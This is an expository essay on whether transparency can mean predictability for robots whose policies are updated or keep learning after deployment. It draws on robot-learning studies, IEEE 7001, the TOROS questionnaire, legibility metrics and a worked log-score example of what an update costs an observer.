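# Transparency as predictability in robots that keep learning

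## How a robot's behaviour can change after it is built

In robotics and AI ethics, transparency often means predictability, so a robot is transparent when the people around it can anticipate what it will do. This standard suits a machine whose behaviour stays the same, since anyone who watches it for long enough learns what to expect. But many newer robots get their behaviour from machine learning, and they can continue or resume learning after they reach their users. Whether predictability can still serve as a standard for these robots depends first on what changes in them and when.

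### Policy, reward and update

A two-armed household robot that folds laundry gets new readings from its cameras and joint sensors many times a second, and it must turn each reading into a movement of its arms. The rule it uses to turn what it senses into an action is called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large robot policies have billions of weights. Formally, a policy is a function π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of situations the robot can tell apart, A is the set of actions open to it, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. Because the policy gives probabilities for actions, even a policy that never changes can produce slightly different movements when the robot encounters the same crumpled shirt twice.

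Engineers often start training a policy by imitation. People steer the arms through many folds, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's output resembles theirs. Reinforcement learning adds trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. Reward is a number that the designers attach to each step of an attempt. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple reward used by Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots fold laundry. Each step gets −1 except the last, which gets 0 if the fold is good and a large negative number if it is not. A good fold therefore totals about −3,000 after 3,000 steps and about −4,500 after 4,500 steps, while a failed one totals far less than either.

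In one round of the loop, the robot folds a shirt, with some random variation in its movements, and a person marks the result as good or bad, which determines the reward. A second network, the value function, estimates the reward still to come from any moment in the attempt, which here is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose the estimate was −2,000 before the robot took hold of the left sleeve and −1,900 fifty steps later. The advantage of those fifty steps is the reward they collected plus the change in the estimate, or −50 + (−1,900) − (−2,000) = +50. The robot is therefore fifty steps closer to a finished shirt than the earlier estimate implied. Training then adjusts the weights to make such a grasp more likely in similar situations, and the robot folds the next shirt with the new weights, which produces data for the next round.

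(In the company's own version, training labels each action positive or negative according to whether its advantage clears a threshold. The policy learns from all the data with the label as an extra input, and the robot then works with the label set to positive.)

The change in the weights is an update, meaning any change to the policy or program after which the system may act differently in the same situation. The reward above does not depend on which sleeve goes first, which is one reason updates can surprise people.

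### Four cases

A frozen policy no longer changes while the robot is in use. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes an example. Figure trained a walking policy entirely in simulation, on thousands of virtual robots that had different physical properties and had to cope with slips, trips and shoves. Part of the reward was for walking like a human. The company then put the same network, unaltered, on ten real robots.

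A maker can also replace one frozen policy with another by gathering data, retraining the policy on its own computers and sending it out as a software update. The laundry robot then behaves consistently between updates but may behave differently as soon as one is installed.

With continual learning there is no final version. The weights go on changing while the robot works, so that Friday's folds reflect Thursday's mistakes.

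A robot that modifies itself can change more than its weights. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, distinguishes the weights, the software around them (prompts, memory, skills and controller code), and the procedure that produces and selects improvements. A robot is learning in the ordinary sense when a fixed procedure adjusts its weights, and modifying itself when it changes its own code, stored instructions or improvement procedure. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature for robots whose changes to their own improvement procedure demonstrably made later improvement more effective, and found none.

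Some designs fall between these cases. In *VLRLA* (2026), the weights stay fixed after release, but the robot's actions also depend on a growing memory of past interactions and the rewards that followed them. Although an engineer who inspects the weights would call this robot frozen, people who live with it should class it with continual learning, because it can handle the same object differently a week later.

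### What runs in practice in 2026

Most deployed systems run frozen policies, and people decide when to replace them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Find Something You Can't Do* that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, are "typically deployed as frozen policies". Zhou and colleagues observe that when robots do improve from experience, a person usually still makes the final choice of which update to adopt.

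The habit has critics. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning entitled *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call it train-then-fix. Engineers train a policy, freeze it, watch its performance sink below some acceptable line, and retrain. The same pattern covers AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the controllers that have steered stratospheric balloons and fusion experiments. Behdin and colleagues think it wasteful wherever two conditions hold: the world is too complex for the system to reach an optimal policy with the resources it has, and a usable reward signal keeps arriving after release. Under those conditions no policy within reach is best for good, so the best learner is one that never stops. (They exempt cases such as checkers, which a program has solved outright.)

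They name four sources of change after deployment. The system's own actions alter its world, as when a recommendation service shifts the tastes of the people it serves. The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or ageing hardware. Goals change because the people in charge want something else. Finally, the system meets situations that its training, being finite, did not include. The laundry robot could meet all four within a year. The family might stop sorting its clothes because the robot copes anyway, the robot's elbow joint might wear, the family might decide it wants shirts on hangers, and the robot might have to handle a wetsuit for the first time.

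Behdin and colleagues simulated wear with a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A learner had to swing the rod upright and keep it there while friction grew roughly with the square of time over a single run of 250,000 steps. The learner updated its policy throughout, and every 30,000 steps the experimenters copied the current policy and ran the copy without further updates. The later copies did as well as the continual learner on a pendulum without rust, but fell behind on the rusting one, because a policy learned at low friction does not produce the larger torques that a stiff joint needs. This is a toy problem, and the experimenters acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap, but it shows that a robot's behaviour can get worse while its policy stays exactly the same.

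Their industrial evidence comes mostly from software. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company collects users' reactions, retrains the model and ships a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. It works this quickly because the learning method needs data from the current policy, and each update makes the previous data stale. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Those figures compare a new model with an older one, so they support learning from live use but are weaker evidence that the learning must never stop. For its coding agent Composer, Cursor produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. Each checkpoint is a frozen policy, but there is no sharp line between releasing versions this often and continual learning.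 For a user, the practical difference is whether any version lasts long enough to become familiar.

The ride-hailing company Lyft is a clearer example. In 2021 it began using reinforcement learning to decide which driver to send to each passenger, with a system that learns from the outcomes of matches in real time. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Lyft's own team said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global rollout, the company ran switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in live operation and compare the results.

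Behdin and colleagues also raise objections to their own thesis, some of them strong. By their definitions, scheduled retraining already counts as adaptation. They accept this but reply that when people trigger the retraining, the system can adapt only to what people have noticed. A more serious objection concerns reward. In the factory, instruments can score every run of a robot vacuum cleaner, but in a home the feedback is sporadic, and a failing sensor can corrupt it. They respond by restricting the thesis to systems whose reward people can trust. This excludes most household robots until something other than a patient owner can score their work.

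Continued learning also raises a safety objection, because engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and measure its limits before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades as the world changes or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. The pendulum example supports their claim about degradation. But their reply does not restore the ability to test exhaustively before release, because a robot that keeps learning has no final version.

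### Robots that learn from their own work

π∗0.6, the Physical Intelligence policy whose reward appears above, learns in rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, the company collected 300 attempts on four robots, retrained, and did the same again. On the harder tasks, a varied laundry basket and an espresso machine, learning from the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. Progress was uneven: in box assembly the hourly output fell after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second. Amin and colleagues also used the method to remove one particular habit. They laid a T-shirt out so that the existing policy often folded it with the collar facing down, ran two rounds of 600 attempts each, and got a policy that folded it correctly 97% of the time. Anyone who had learned to expect the collar face down would now be wrong.

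Each version of π∗0.6 finishes learning before it is deployed, and its policy then stays fixed until a new version replaces it. Amin and colleagues say they update in batches for convenience, and they suggest live updating as future work.

PARTS, the method that Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, also stops learning before the robot is put to use. It leaves a pretrained policy frozen and trains small corrections for the few moments where that policy tends to fail, such as pushing an earbud into its case. Each correction can change only certain aspects of the movement, such as how far the gripper closes, and only within set limits. With an average of tens of minutes of practice per task, the rate at which robots completed the whole task rose from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a one-armed one. A comparison method that also updated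 the underlying policy performed worse after training than before, given the same amount of robot time. It sometimes made the robot worse at things it had previously done reliably, such as unplugging a cable.

In FIND, the system of Fang and colleagues, the policy changes while the robot acts. A vision-language model identifies which of eight tabletop tasks are possible in the current scene, favours those with low recent success, and scores each attempt from photographs taken before and after. Training runs alongside, and the robot switches to the newest weights as they become available. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to step in 30 times, mostly because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The automatic scoring partly addresses the concern that robots in homes lack a reward signal, but here the robot was practising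 in a laboratory, not working for a customer.

The closest robotic case to continual learning in use comes from the robot maker AgiBot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails and packed shoes, all with one shared policy. A central computer pooled their attempts with corrections from human operators and sent all the robots an updated policy after every 50 training steps. The average score across eight tasks reached 0.95. On the long tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the same method without the live stage. Each run lasted four hours, so the robots learned during operation, but only for a limited time.

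*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to a fleet of 96 robots, raising their success rate at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. It updates the robots' policy by training it to imitate the fleet's own successful attempts, which is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. Robots on the same task may run different versions of the policy at the same time, so a worker used to one robot may misjudge how the identical-looking one beside it will behave.

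Commercial examples are less detailed. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'* describes robots that staff can teach by showing them a task and correcting them on the spot. The robots already work in manufacturing and electronics disassembly. The report doesn't name the learning method, and it is unclear whether a correction changes the weights or only a stored instruction.

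Suppose the owner of the laundry robot has lived with it for three months. She knows that it starts with the left sleeve, that it pauses before it reaches for the basket, and how much room to leave when she walks past. She learned this by watching one policy, and while that policy stays frozen, her expectations stay reliable as long as the joints and the laundry remain roughly as they were. If the maker adds a PARTS-style bounded correction, most of her expectations probably still hold. After a full retraining or an afternoon of live updates, she cannot tell which ones still hold until she has watched the robot all over again.

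## What it means to define transparency as predictability

The owner of the laundry robot can anticipate much of what it does, and on one account that is all transparency requires. Miller (2014) wrote in *Delegation and transparency*, a book chapter on supervising automated systems, that transparency "is essentially the opposite of unpredictability". In a 2017 conference paper on the pitfalls of dealing with autonomous machines, Iden defined it as "the possibility to anticipate imminent actions by the autonomous system", based on past and current interactions with it. Alonso and de la Puente (2018) quote both definitions in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on people and robots that share control of a task, and count predictability and observability among the most common meanings of transparency.

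### The two definitions up close

Iden's definition covers only imminent actions, so a robot could satisfy it today even if nobody could predict how it will behave next month. The definition also limits the evidence to what a person has seen of the robot before and what she sees now, which rules out reading the source code. If the robot keeps learning, an update can make her previous experience out of date overnight, whereas the current interaction always involves the policy that is running now. She can see the robot slow down and turn towards the basket whichever version is installed, but she still has to interpret those movements, and an update can change what they mean.

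Miller opposes demands to foresee everything, although his sentence sounds like one. In the same chapter, he argues that transparency "does not make sense as naively formulated", because people who had to keep track of everything a machine was doing, and why, would save no effort by using it. His alternative is delegation, which he explains in a companion paper, *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014), using the "plays" of American football. In a Hail Mary pass, several players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws to one of them. Many different combinations of runs, dodges and throws would count as a Hail Mary, but carrying the ball forward would not, even if it gained more ground. A captain who calls the play knows what kind of thing will happen, but not who will run where.

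A supervisor who has delegated in this way mostly needs to hear about departures from the plan. Miller's example is a senior anaesthesiologist who reviews her subordinates' plans, gets periodic updates, and expects an interruption only when something deviates significantly. In that setting, the opposite of unpredictability is probably the absence of surprises relative to the agreed plan, rather than advance knowledge of each movement. A learning robot can meet this standard much more easily, because its behaviour can change a great deal within the plan.

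Miller also sees a weakness in it, which is that instructions depend on a "backplane" of unstated conventions. For example, no captain tells the team not to shoot the opposing players. Machines have only fragments of this background, such as a drone's built-in rule to return to a set point when it loses its control signal. Miller expects the mix of explicit instruction and unstated assumption to produce surprises in any moderately complex system. Learning makes this worse, because an update might leave the instruction to fold the shirts intact but remove a habit that nobody thought to write down, such as not reaching across a person's lap to get one.

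### Rival accounts

Alonso and de la Puente call transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings. Exoskeleton engineers use it to mean that the wearer feels no resistance from the machine. The serious alternatives to defining transparency as predictability are closer in meaning to predictability than this one is.

One is observability, the degree to which an observer can tell what the system is doing and what state it is in now. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* gives designers the rule that the goals, activities or effects of automation should be directly observable on the operator's displays. The experimenters applied the rule to equipment such as interlocks and controllers in a simulated nuclear power plant, with licensed operating crews. An operator with a good display can see that a valve is closing even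 if she had not predicted that it would.

Another rival definition, from Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, describes transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making. Alonso and de la Puente quote a similar definition from a 2018 paper by Miller, who is also the source of the literature's best-known slogan for predictability. Under Miller's definition, automation is transparent when people can inspect it and readily learn its mechanisms and rationale.

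Kim and Hinds (2006) define transparency as "the robot offering explanations of its actions". Explanation and prediction overlap here too. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, listed questions that an explaining system should be able to answer. One of them, "Why did the system do that and not something else?", is about the past. Others are about when the system succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it, and answering those requires saying something about the future.

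Many researchers combine the accounts. According to a popular formula, people should understand what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A model by Chen and colleagues arranges similar elements in levels, with the current state and goals at the bottom, the reasoning above them, and projections of the future at the top. In these views, predictability is one part of transparency, and a robot can have the other parts without being predictable.

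### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, avoided the disagreement by writing its own definition. Its standard 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), applies to robots and to software such as medical diagnosis systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the reasoning behind it. The IEEE defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

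The definition in 7001 does not mention anticipation, and it differs in kind from Iden's because it requires someone to supply information. Predictability is a match between what a robot does and what someone expects, and a robot can achieve it by being monotonous, without anyone supplying information.

The appropriate information depends on the recipient. The draft distinguishes five groups of recipients and gives each a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor checks whether the property at a given level is demonstrably present.

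| Group | A modest level | More demanding levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End users | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | An interactive simulation; answers to "why did you just do that?"; answers to "what would you do if … ?" |
| Public and bystanders | The robot identifies itself as a machine | Warnings, and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents that show how the maker checked the system | A simulation model; source code and test materials; for learning systems, the make-up and origin of the training data |
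| Accident investigators | A recording of the scene before and during an accident | Time-stamped logs of sensor readings, commands and movements; the robot's high-level decisions; the reasons for them; tools to display the log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | An ethical risk assessment; ethical governance; complete audit trails |

Prediction matters most in the first row. The manual lists forecasts of the robot's behavior, and the "what would you do if" function lets users ask for more. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot what it would do if she fell down or forgot to take her medicine. The answers could help her build a mental model of how the robot would behave in situations she has not seen and would not want to stage. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, robots could not do this.

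Most of the other rows concern a robot's past behaviour or its internal workings. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot whose only transparency feature is a recording device could comply even if nobody near it could predict its next move. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a claim of compliance alone would mislead, and they want makers to report the level for each group.

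Winfield and colleagues write that transparency may be very hard to design into neural networks or systems that learn continually, and that it was still a research question how to verify learning systems to the standard's higher levels. In their worked example, an imaginary company specifying a vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides that the machine need not log the reasons for its decisions, partly because it will have few behaviours and partly because it will not learn. They still think it is worth assessing the transparency of learning systems, especially if the assessment exposes gaps.

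When a robot that keeps learning answers a "what would you do if" question, it describes its current policy, which may change. If it says in March that it would call an ambulance, the answer can be honest, causally relevant and in the form the user needs, but wrong by April. The user would need to know how long each answer holds, or be told when it has changed.

### Three test cases

The residents of an apartment block may know from ten years of use that their lift stops at the third floor whether or not anyone has pressed the button, even though its control cabinet is locked and nobody in the building knows how it works. By Iden's definition the lift is transparent to them, though every other account above would call it opaque. What they know is enough on an ordinary day, as a defender of predictability can point out, but it covers only conditions they have lived through. They can't say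 what the lift will do in a power cut, and they can't open the cabinet to find out. If a technician replaces the controller one night, they will learn of it only when the lift does something they didn't expect. Predictability is therefore not sufficient for transparency, unless "transparent" means only that the residents can use the lift.

Suppose a delivery robot's maker has published all its code, and one line makes the robot choose left or right at random at a certain fork in the path. Nobody, including the programmer who wrote that line, can say which way the robot will go. The robot exposes its decision process completely but fails Iden's test, so predictability does not seem necessary for transparency either. A good reply is that a reader of the code can still predict that the robot will go left about half the time and never turn back. This reply works, but it changes the standard from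 predicting the robot's next action, as Iden asked, to predicting the range and frequency of its actions.

The coin-tossing robot is also easy to inspect, because the relevant line of code is short. Winfield and colleagues report that a harder question came up during the drafting of 7001, which was whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges. A maker could publish the billions of weights of a network that contains no randomness without helping the neighbours predict what the robot will do next.

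The last case is a care robot that explains its actions well, but only afterwards. One morning it pushes a chair across the room without warning. When its user asks why, it replies, truthfully, that she had been steadying herself on the table and that a seat within reach would lower her risk of falling. This robot would do well on the "why did you just do that?" level of 7001, and its logs would help an accident investigator, but it would startle its user several times a day.

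The objection that such a robot would soon become predictable is strong if its policy is frozen. A correct explanation identifies what made the difference, which tells the user what to expect when the same thing happens again. After twenty explanations, the user should be able to anticipate the chair. But if the robot keeps learning, an explanation of Tuesday's behaviour stays true of Tuesday and may be useless for predicting Wednesday's. Updates therefore make explanations much less useful for prediction, while doing little harm to their value as a record of what happened, which is how investigators and lawyers use them.

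People who adopt predictability as their only standard of transparency give up the ability to look inside a robot, to ask why it acts as it does, and to say anything about conditions that nobody has yet observed. This doesn't refute Miller or Iden, who can define transparency as they like.

### What people mean when they call a robot transparent

In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) studied whether people without training in robotics separate these ideas. They did so to build a questionnaire called TOROS. They began with 64 statements, divided equally among explainability, legibility (here, how readily people understand what the robot is doing), predictability, and what they called meta-understanding, a person's overall mental model of how the robot works.

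In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories covered every combination of high or low explainability, legibility and predictability. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Dropping weak and redundant statements left 26 in three groups, with ten on illegibility, seven on explainability and nine on predictability. Meta-understanding did not form its own group.

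In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of the robot Pepper behaving more or less transparently and responded to the 26 statements in English, German or Italian. The three-group structure fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German ones less well.

So people seem to treat predictability as distinct. But researchers use the labels differently. Much of the illegibility group concerns the robot as a whole ("The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"), whereas roboticists usually call a movement legible when it reveals its goal to someone who doesn't yet know it. Wortham and colleagues define transparency as the extent to which users understand a robot's ability, intent and situational constraints. Alonso and de la Puente classify this definition under observability, while Angelopoulos and colleagues cite it as an example of legibility.

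Explanations raised the robot's perceived predictability more than predictable behaviour did. Changing the story so that the robot explained itself accounted for about 12% of the variation in predictability scores that the other factors left over. Changing it so that the robot behaved more predictably also raised the scores, but accounted for only about 7%.

The comparison is rough, because the two changes to the story may not have been equally large. TOROS also measures only whether people feel confident about the robot's next moves, not whether their predictions would be right. Still, the result suggests a risk that a learning robot that talks fluently about its actions will keep seeming predictable right after an update, when its owner's expectations are least reliable.

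### When an opaque robot is the better partner

Most of this literature assumes that more transparency improves teamwork. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) tested this assumption with a mathematical model in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* and found exceptions.

In the model a person and a robot share the same reward, but the person doesn't know the robot's type, for instance whether it can reach distant objects. She starts with a belief b about the type and revises it as she watches the robot act. A robot is opaque if she ends up with the same belief whichever type it is. The best joint plan follows from an equation for the value V of being in situation s with belief b:

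V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σᵢ b(θᵢ) · V(s′ᵢ, b′ᵢ)

Here r(s) is the immediate reward, b(θᵢ) is the probability the person gives to type θᵢ, and (s′ᵢ, b′ᵢ) is the situation and belief that follow if the robot is of that type. The maximum is taken jointly over the person's action and one action for each type of robot. Because the equation includes beliefs, an action that reveals the robot's type gains value from what it teaches the person, but only as far as this improves the final result.

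A small example shows that opaque behavior can be optimal. A person and a robot jointly move a point along a line, starting at 0.6. They have five steps, and they earn 1 if they finish at position 0 and 2 if they finish at position 2. On each step, the person can move the point by 0.2 in either direction or leave it alone. A "capable" robot can add 0.1 in either direction, while a "confused" one can only subtract 0.1. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that her partner is capable. To reach position 2, both must move the point right as far as they can on every step. The optimal solution is for both types of robot to head left from the start and collect the smaller reward, so the person doesn't learn which type she is working with.

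(This depends on how fast the person learns. If she could identify the robot from a single move, she could push right once and still have time to turn back, for an expected reward of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 instead of 1.)

Sagheb and colleagues found the same pattern across many simulated starting points. Opacity was optimal more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. They then tested 43 people. Some shared control of a simulated car online, and others stacked blocks with a robot arm. In these short tasks, people scored higher with the opaque robot and rated it about as highly as the transparent one.

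The example also shows that transparency is more than the opposite of unpredictability. The opaque robot's behaviour is very easy to predict, since it goes left every time, whichever type it is. Yet the person working with it never learns what it can do. The robot hides its capability, as the locked lift did, but here the concealment is part of the best plan.

The finding has limits that matter for learning robots. The transparent robot in the experiments received a bonus for informative actions, which took extra time. A robot that could convey the same information with a light or a spoken sentence might avoid that trade-off. The model also assumes that the robot's type stays fixed, but a household robot's abilities change over years of working with the same people. Sagheb and colleagues find transparency to be the better choice in long interactions. Results on other kinds of automation also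 favor transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used an automated system more accurately when it was more transparent, and that letting them choose the level of transparency brought no further gain.

### Why people want predictability, and what survives change

If predictability is only one part of transparency, it needs its own justification, and the most basic is that people share space with machines. Someone carrying a hot pan past the laundry robot has no time to ask it a question or read a log. Winfield and colleagues add that a care robot should never do anything that would frighten a frail or anxious person. People need predictability just as much when the robot learns. The robot can provide it in the moment by slowing down, signalling, or finishing one movement before it starts another, but only if these cues keep their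 meaning from one version of the robot to the next.

Delegation also depends on predictability, since people hand over a task only when they trust the machine to do it. In the first TOROS experiment, participants trusted the more predictable robot's performance more and accepted it more, but did not place more moral trust in it. People usually base trust in performance on a track record, and an update weakens that basis because the record describes the old policy. Updates are less of a problem in Miller's frame, because a supervisor can keep delegating as long as the robot stays within the play, even if it now runs the play differently. The burden then shifts to whoever has to make sure that learning never takes the robot outside the frame.

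The argument with the widest reach comes from law. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that algorithms that take over social functions should be "predictable to those they govern", and they compare them to courts. Under the principle of *stare decisis*, judges follow precedent whenever possible. This lets people sign contracts knowing how a court will enforce them, though to an engineer it can look perverse to tie the future to the past when methods keep improving. On this view, the legal system's job is to provide a stable setting in which citizens can optimise their own lives, not necessarily to optimise society.

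Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat predictability and transparency as separate requirements. They argue for transparency with the example of a bank whose software turns down black applicants even though it isn't given their race. An auditor would have to inspect the software to find out why, which would be easier with a decision tree than with a neural network. An applicant who could predict the refusal perfectly would still have good reason to demand that inspection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also think that, even if the programmers of a more general AI do everything right, they may be unable to predict its specific behaviour beyond the fact that it will be safe.

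The precedent argument applies fully to learning robots, and it counts against reinforcement learning in particular. Reinforcement learning changes behaviour wherever a different action would have earned more reward, which reflects the engineer's attitude that *stare decisis* restrains. An owner who has arranged her kitchen and her mornings around the robot's habits is inconvenienced each time they change, even if every change increases the robot's reward.

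Courts do sometimes overrule old decisions, but people can still rely on contracts because this happens rarely and in public, with written reasons that lawyers can read before they draft the next agreement. A robot maker could offer its customers something similar by releasing a new frozen policy twice a year with a description of what will be different. If a robot adjusts its weights every night, nobody has a chance to announce the change, and often nobody knows what changed.

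## Who predicts what, how far ahead and how well

The owner of the laundry robot can predict that it will start with the left sleeve, but not the angle of its elbow two seconds from now. An engineer running the same weights in a simulator could probably predict that angle. Neither of them can predict how the robot will fold after its next retraining. Whether the robot is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting, what information they have, what they are trying to predict, how far ahead, and how accurate they need to be.

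*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the prediction of AI systems as a research field in its own right, puts all four into one definition. Slightly simplified, a system's unpredictability is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | history), v ) ], with the minimum taken over all predictors p̂ in a set F

Here V is the quantity predicted, h is how long after the end of the history it is predicted for, and v is its actual value. S is a penalty for bad forecasts. F is the set of predictors that a given amount of data and computing power allows. Changing F, V, h or S changes Q, even if the system stays the same.

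The paper's example is a set of six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's failures depend only on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a simple rule knows when to stay at home. Two others need a rule that covers both bends and fog. For another two, no simple rule about bends and fog works, and their passengers run the same average risk without being able to avoid it. (A low Q is no praise in itself, since a robot that drops every shirt is perfectly predictable.)

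Q depends on the best predictor in the set, which is unlikely to be the robot's owner. She forgets things and reads too much into one bad morning. Measuring whether the robot is transparent to her requires scoring her own forecast.

### Expected movements and revealing movements

Research on robot motion usually examines how well a person nearby can predict a single movement or its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) drew a distinction that the field still uses. A movement is predictable if someone who knows the goal would have expected it, and legible if someone who sees the movement can quickly work out the goal. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot's intentions would be clear if it moved as people expected. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the distinction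 to handwriting. People can write legibly for others with some effort, but nobody expects such careful handwriting in a private diary.

In October 2026 Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, gave both properties a formula. Predictability is the mean log-likelihood of the robot's motion under human expectations:

M_pred = (1/N) · log p_H(ξ | g\*, s)

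The robot's completed movement is ξ, divided into N steps. Its actual goal is g\*, the surrounding situation is s, and p_H is the probability that human expectations give. Legibility has the goal and the movement the other way round:

M_leg = ∫ w(t) · p_H(g\* | ξ up to time t, s) dt ÷ ∫ w(t) dt

The weight w(t) shrinks as time passes, so a movement scores higher if it reveals the goal early.

Suppose two mugs stand side by side and the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. People expect a straight reach, so M_pred is high for that path, but during the first half of the reach an onlooker would give each mug about a 50% chance of being the goal. If the hand swings out to the right, the onlooker knows the goal almost at once, but the path looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal.

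To test this, Dragan and colleagues asked people to watch recorded reaching movements, guess the goal from the opening portion of each, and rate their confidence. The results confirmed that the two properties can conflict. The 2014 paper, which combines this work with a method for generating legible motion, used a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor. It also reports that some exaggeration helps to convey the goal, but past a threshold the unexpectedness confuses people and lowers their confidence, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far their planner could stray from the expected path.

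Using either formula requires a source for p_H. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that observers expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. Pagliarani and colleagues find this assumption convenient but restrictive, because people might not reproduce the robot's calculations in their heads. They propose collecting demonstrations of how people would do the task themselves, fitting a probability distribution to those demonstrations, and lowering the probability of movements that make people step in. They call the result a proxy and want researchers to check it against how well people anticipate the robot.

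Because M_pred is an average, a robot that makes one sudden lunge can score better than one that never lunges. If people give 0.9 to each ordinary step of a 1,000-step movement and 0.001 to a single lunge, the lunge lowers the mean only from −0.105 to −0.112. A robot that never lunges but gets 0.88 on every step scores −0.128, which is worse. Pagliarani and colleagues accept that one unexplained lunge can outweigh many normal trials, and they want evaluators to report rare events separately.

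The choice of what to predict matters at least as much. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide hallway while a slow wheeled robot came the other way. One version of the robot moved to make its destination clear. In a hallway, an efficient path to one end can't be mistaken for a path to the other, so the most predictable movement is also the most legible. Yet people walked less smoothly around this robot than around versions that signalled a passing side, and complained that it "ignored my location". They already knew its destination but needed to know which side it would pass on.

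The two parties had settled on a comfortable clearance 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before they were closest with the robots that signalled a side, compared with 0.08 seconds with the destination robot. Goyal and colleagues added this measure after the experiment, and some of the signalling robots also did more of the dodging, which may explain part of the benefit. But a robot that signalled a randomly chosen side and stuck to it also did far better than the destination robot.

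### What an update costs the observer

Take a robot that passes people on the left nine times out of ten, and a user who knows this and gives 0.9 to "passes on the left". Her log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. It is ln 0.9 = −0.105 when the robot passes on the left and ln 0.1 = −2.303 when it passes on the right. Zero would be a perfect score. On average she gets

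0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325

Overnight the robot receives an update, and it now passes on the left 60% of the time. Nobody tells her, so she still says 0.9:

0.6 × (−0.105) + 0.4 × (−2.303) = −0.984

A user who knows the new rate says 0.6 and scores

0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673

The difference between the last two, 0.311, is what stale knowledge costs. The remaining 0.673 is randomness in the robot, and knowing the rate doesn't remove it. In information theory these are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the entropy, and the log penalty is always their sum. Measured from the day before, her score has fallen by 0.659. Slightly less than half of that is stale knowledge, and the rest arises because the robot has become more random. ("Random" here means random to someone in the hallway. If the robot always passes on the right when its battery is low, an engineer who can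 see the charge level will beat both users.)

The two parts have different remedies. If the update had made the robot pass on the right every time, the user would score −2.303, much worse than before, even though the robot would be perfectly regular. All of that penalty would come from stale knowledge, and a few encounters would correct it. Learning takes longer in the 60% case. Starting with even odds between the old rate and the new one, she needs about ten encounters on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the new one, and she never catches up if the robot changes more often than that.

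Prediction across updates means predicting how a system will behave after it changes, using only what is known before the change. In the example, it is measured by the average score that the user's forecast from the evening before the update earns on the new behaviour. The better-informed user's score of −0.673 counts as prediction across updates only if she knew the 60% rate in advance, perhaps because the maker had tested the new version and published the rate. If she learned it by watching the robot for a week after the update, she is predicting a version she has already observed, which is easier.

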